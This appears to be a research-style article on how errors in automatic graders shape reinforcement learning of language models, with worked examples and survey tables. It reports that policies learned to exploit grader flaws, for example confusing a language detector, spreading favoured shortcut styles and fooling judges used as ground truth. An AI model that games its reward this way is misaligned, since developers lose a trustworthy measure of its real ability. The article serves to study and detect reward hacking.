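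The effect of noise also depends on whether researchers reverse rewards for individual answers or for whole questions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. In a separate study, Lv and colleagues expected that reversing rewards for individual answers, instead of for whole questions, would have little effect on the final result.

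### A shortcut that starts in 2% of outputs

An invented example shows how a systematic error can grow. Suppose 2% of a policy's outputs have a style that the grader always accepts, and all of these outputs are wrong. Half of the other outputs are right. The grader judges those perfectly, so they earn 0.5 on average. At each step, training multiplies the share of each group by its average reward and rescales the shares to add up to 1:

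new share = old share × group's average reward / average reward of all outputs

The style receives twice as much reward as the rest, so its odds (its share divided by the share of everything else) double at each step. They start at 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204 and reach 0.0204 × 2¹⁰ = 20.9 after ten steps, which is a share of 20.9/21.9, or about 95%.

| Step | Outputs in the style | Average reward | Correct outputs | Missed error rate |
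|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0.51 | 49.0% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 0.70 | 30.2% | 56.6% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.98 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

A developer who tested the grader on the policy's outputs before training would have measured a missed-error rate of 3.9%, no false alarms and a J of 0.96. After that, only the mix of outputs changed.

The example is much simpler than real training, which makes small adjustments to parameters that affect many outputs at once. One step in the example could stand for many real ones. Developers also often penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, which would slow the style's growth or stop it early. Finally, the example assumes that the policy can use the style on every prompt.

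The most important assumption is that the other outputs never improve. If the policy also learned to solve the problems, the average reward of those outputs would rise towards 1 and the style would lose its advantage. The outcome depends largely on whether the policy learns the task or the shortcut faster. In the extreme case, a single step would remove every output that the grader rejects, leaving 2 parts style to 49 parts right answers. The grader accepts all of these, so the style would stay at 2/51, or 3.9%. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of filtering as its baseline.

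The grader also has to reward the shortcut reliably. If it accepted the style only half the time, the style would earn an average reward of 0.5, the same as everything else, and training would not make it more common.

### Planting errors in a grader

Egashira and colleagues tested these ideas on sums of three to six decimal numbers. A program can check such sums exactly, so the team could give the grader any errors they chose and still track the policy's true accuracy. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 20% accuracy.

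Moderate random errors and systematic false alarms mostly delayed learning. One grader rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both could then keep improving at arithmetic.

Systematic missed errors did lasting damage. In some runs, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct grader but ended at 0.6% with one trigger word, because that word went with a way of writing in which the model made up its result. With another word, which the model could add to its normal working, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% once nearly every output earned the full reward. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

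To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t

The true advantage is how much better a perfect grader would rate an output than other answers to the same question. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found that the result depended on C(t) and on how common the phrase was at the start.

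| | Phrase goes with better answers | Phrase goes with worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare at the start | Phrase spreads and accuracy levels off | Phrase dies out and does little harm |

The invented style belongs in the bottom right cell because it is rare and always wrong. The example therefore probably exaggerates its danger, at least on tasks that the policy can learn quickly. A rare shortcut could still come to dominate the policy's behavior on a task where honest progress is slow.

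A grader that misses fewer errors can produce a worse policy. When the grader accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, its missed error rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. A version that accepted near misses on only one side missed fewer errors at the start but produced less accurate policies, especially with OLMo, apparently because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

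### The same error rate with different results

Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems, using a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the grader's error rate fixed, but in some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one.

At the start of training, an average of 12.8% of the outputs the grader accepted were wrong. When the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, this share fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% and accuracy was 84.0%. The results differed because the problems share parameters. If the grader rejects a wrong answer on most problems, training on them also makes the model less likely to give that answer on the few where the grader accepts it. If the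 grader accepts it on every problem, training has no such effect. The difference disappeared when the team gave each problem separate parameters.

The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is weak evidence that training amplified the shared mistake, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, with a median of 11%. A higher learning rate produced a large rise in all ten runs, but it also changed the results for unshared mistakes. The difference between shared and unshared mistakes is better supported, since it appeared at every learning rate where training was stable.

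Counting a grader's errors is a poor way to decide which ones to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points of accuracy. Errors that reward the same habit on every prompt, such as a confident opening line, deserve more attention than an equal number of unrelated errors.

Some natural errors stay harmless during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these gaps raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tasks by only 0.20. They also report that the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 800 steps. The errors were tied to particular tasks, so the policy could not learn a general way to exploit them.

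### Earlier work on overoptimization

Researchers measured the harm from optimising for an imperfect grader before reinforcement learning with automatic checks became common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth, and trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons that the large model had labelled. As a policy's score from a small reward model improved, its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

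Formulas fitted to these curves use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one:

true score with best-of-N = d(α − βd)

true score with reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. With best-of-N, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The team chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and the formula also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

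The normally distributed noise in the previous section's formula cannot explain the fall, because it reduces the gain in true score but never reverses it. The reward models must have had another kind of noise or systematic errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly treats a language model judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in its experiments exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps.

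The 2022 experiments do not show how far human judgments would have fallen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement learning formula fits those methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work did not find an equally clear rule for the amount of preference data.

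### How a grader's accuracy drifts

A grader can also become less accurate because better models make subtler mistakes, even if the policy hasn't found a trick. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. J cannot be higher than the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, so it was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's answers.

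Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to notice. Stronger models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through the solution, like the pupil in the second section who believed there were 27 eggs. The two Qwen models are related, which may have made the drop larger, but nearly all the judges showed the same trend.

These were separate, finished models, not one policy at successive stages of training. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy produces errors that its grader will accept, but add that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. That caveat applies best to graders that use an answer key or run tests. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a measurement for judges that apply a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer).

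Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, three frontier models judged the same answers as the grader. The researchers then calculated, among the criteria that the grader had newly counted as met since the previous check, the share that all three frontier models rejected.

| Grader and subject | Agreement with frontier models before training | Wrong share of new credits |
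|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong could rise even if the grader missed errors at a constant rate, because wrong credits make up more of the new ones as the policy runs out of real improvements. But the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

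GPT-4o-mini made largely the same kinds of mistakes throughout training. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely mentioned the right topic. A test on early outputs could therefore have identified the main weaknesses, but not how much the policy would later benefit from them.

An accurate grader does not help if the rubric leaves out something important. Even with the stronger grader, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's. Testing whether a grader applies its criteria correctly will not detect this problem.

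### What a test has to sample

To find out whether a grader's errors are growing, a developer has to test the grader repeatedly during training, using the current policy's outputs. Natural errors from another model are not enough, because that model was not trained on this grader's verdicts.

In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much per token, which was too expensive for grading every training answer but affordable for occasional checks. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

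The size of the gap between two judges' scores is not very informative, because one judge may simply be more generous. The useful signal is that the scores diverge, since a constant difference in generosity cannot make one fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues also reduced the problem by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. On scientific questions, this raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%.

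Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of a grader's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is a sensible minimum, but the best policy in Yang and colleagues' run came less than halfway through, so a developer who checked only at the start and end would have missed it.

The repeated samples can be small. In the invented example, 50 outputs drawn before training have a 36% chance of including none in the favoured style. After five training steps, 50 outputs would include about 20 in that style. The quickest way to find such a pattern is to review outputs that the grader accepted.

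A stronger judge can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning models as graders learned to write answers that also fooled the judge used as ground truth. Where no program can check the answers, people should grade some of each sample.
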